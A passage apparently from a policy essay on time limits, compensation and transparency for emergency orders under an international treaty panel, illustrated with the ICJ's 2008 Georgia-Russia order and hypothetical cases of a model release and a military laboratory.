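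Time limits matter because a temporary order can last for years before a court decides whether it has jurisdiction. In October 2008, after the war between Georgia and Russia, the International Court of Justice ordered both countries to refrain from racial discrimination while it considered Georgia's complaint. The order ended in April 2011, when the court decided that it had no jurisdiction. It did little harm because it mostly repeated existing duties, but a laboratory that had to wait two and a half years for its DNA would have closed.

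The panel should also publish an account of every emergency measure, including those that lapse, with the evidence it had and what it learned later. If the suspicion was wrong, the treaty fund could compensate the company for its losses. This would make developers more willing to obey an order before anyone has proved a violation. A government that withheld evidence to delay a rival's product should pay the compensation itself and lose the right to request emergency measures for a year.

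In the case of the published model, an order on 10 March could have blocked the release until 8 June, 36 days after the planned date, if the governments that host the company's computers or the file-sharing sites had enforced it. At the military laboratory, an order to hold shipments to the institute would have taken effect within hours, five months before the 28 governments acted on their own, although nobody could have sealed the freezers.
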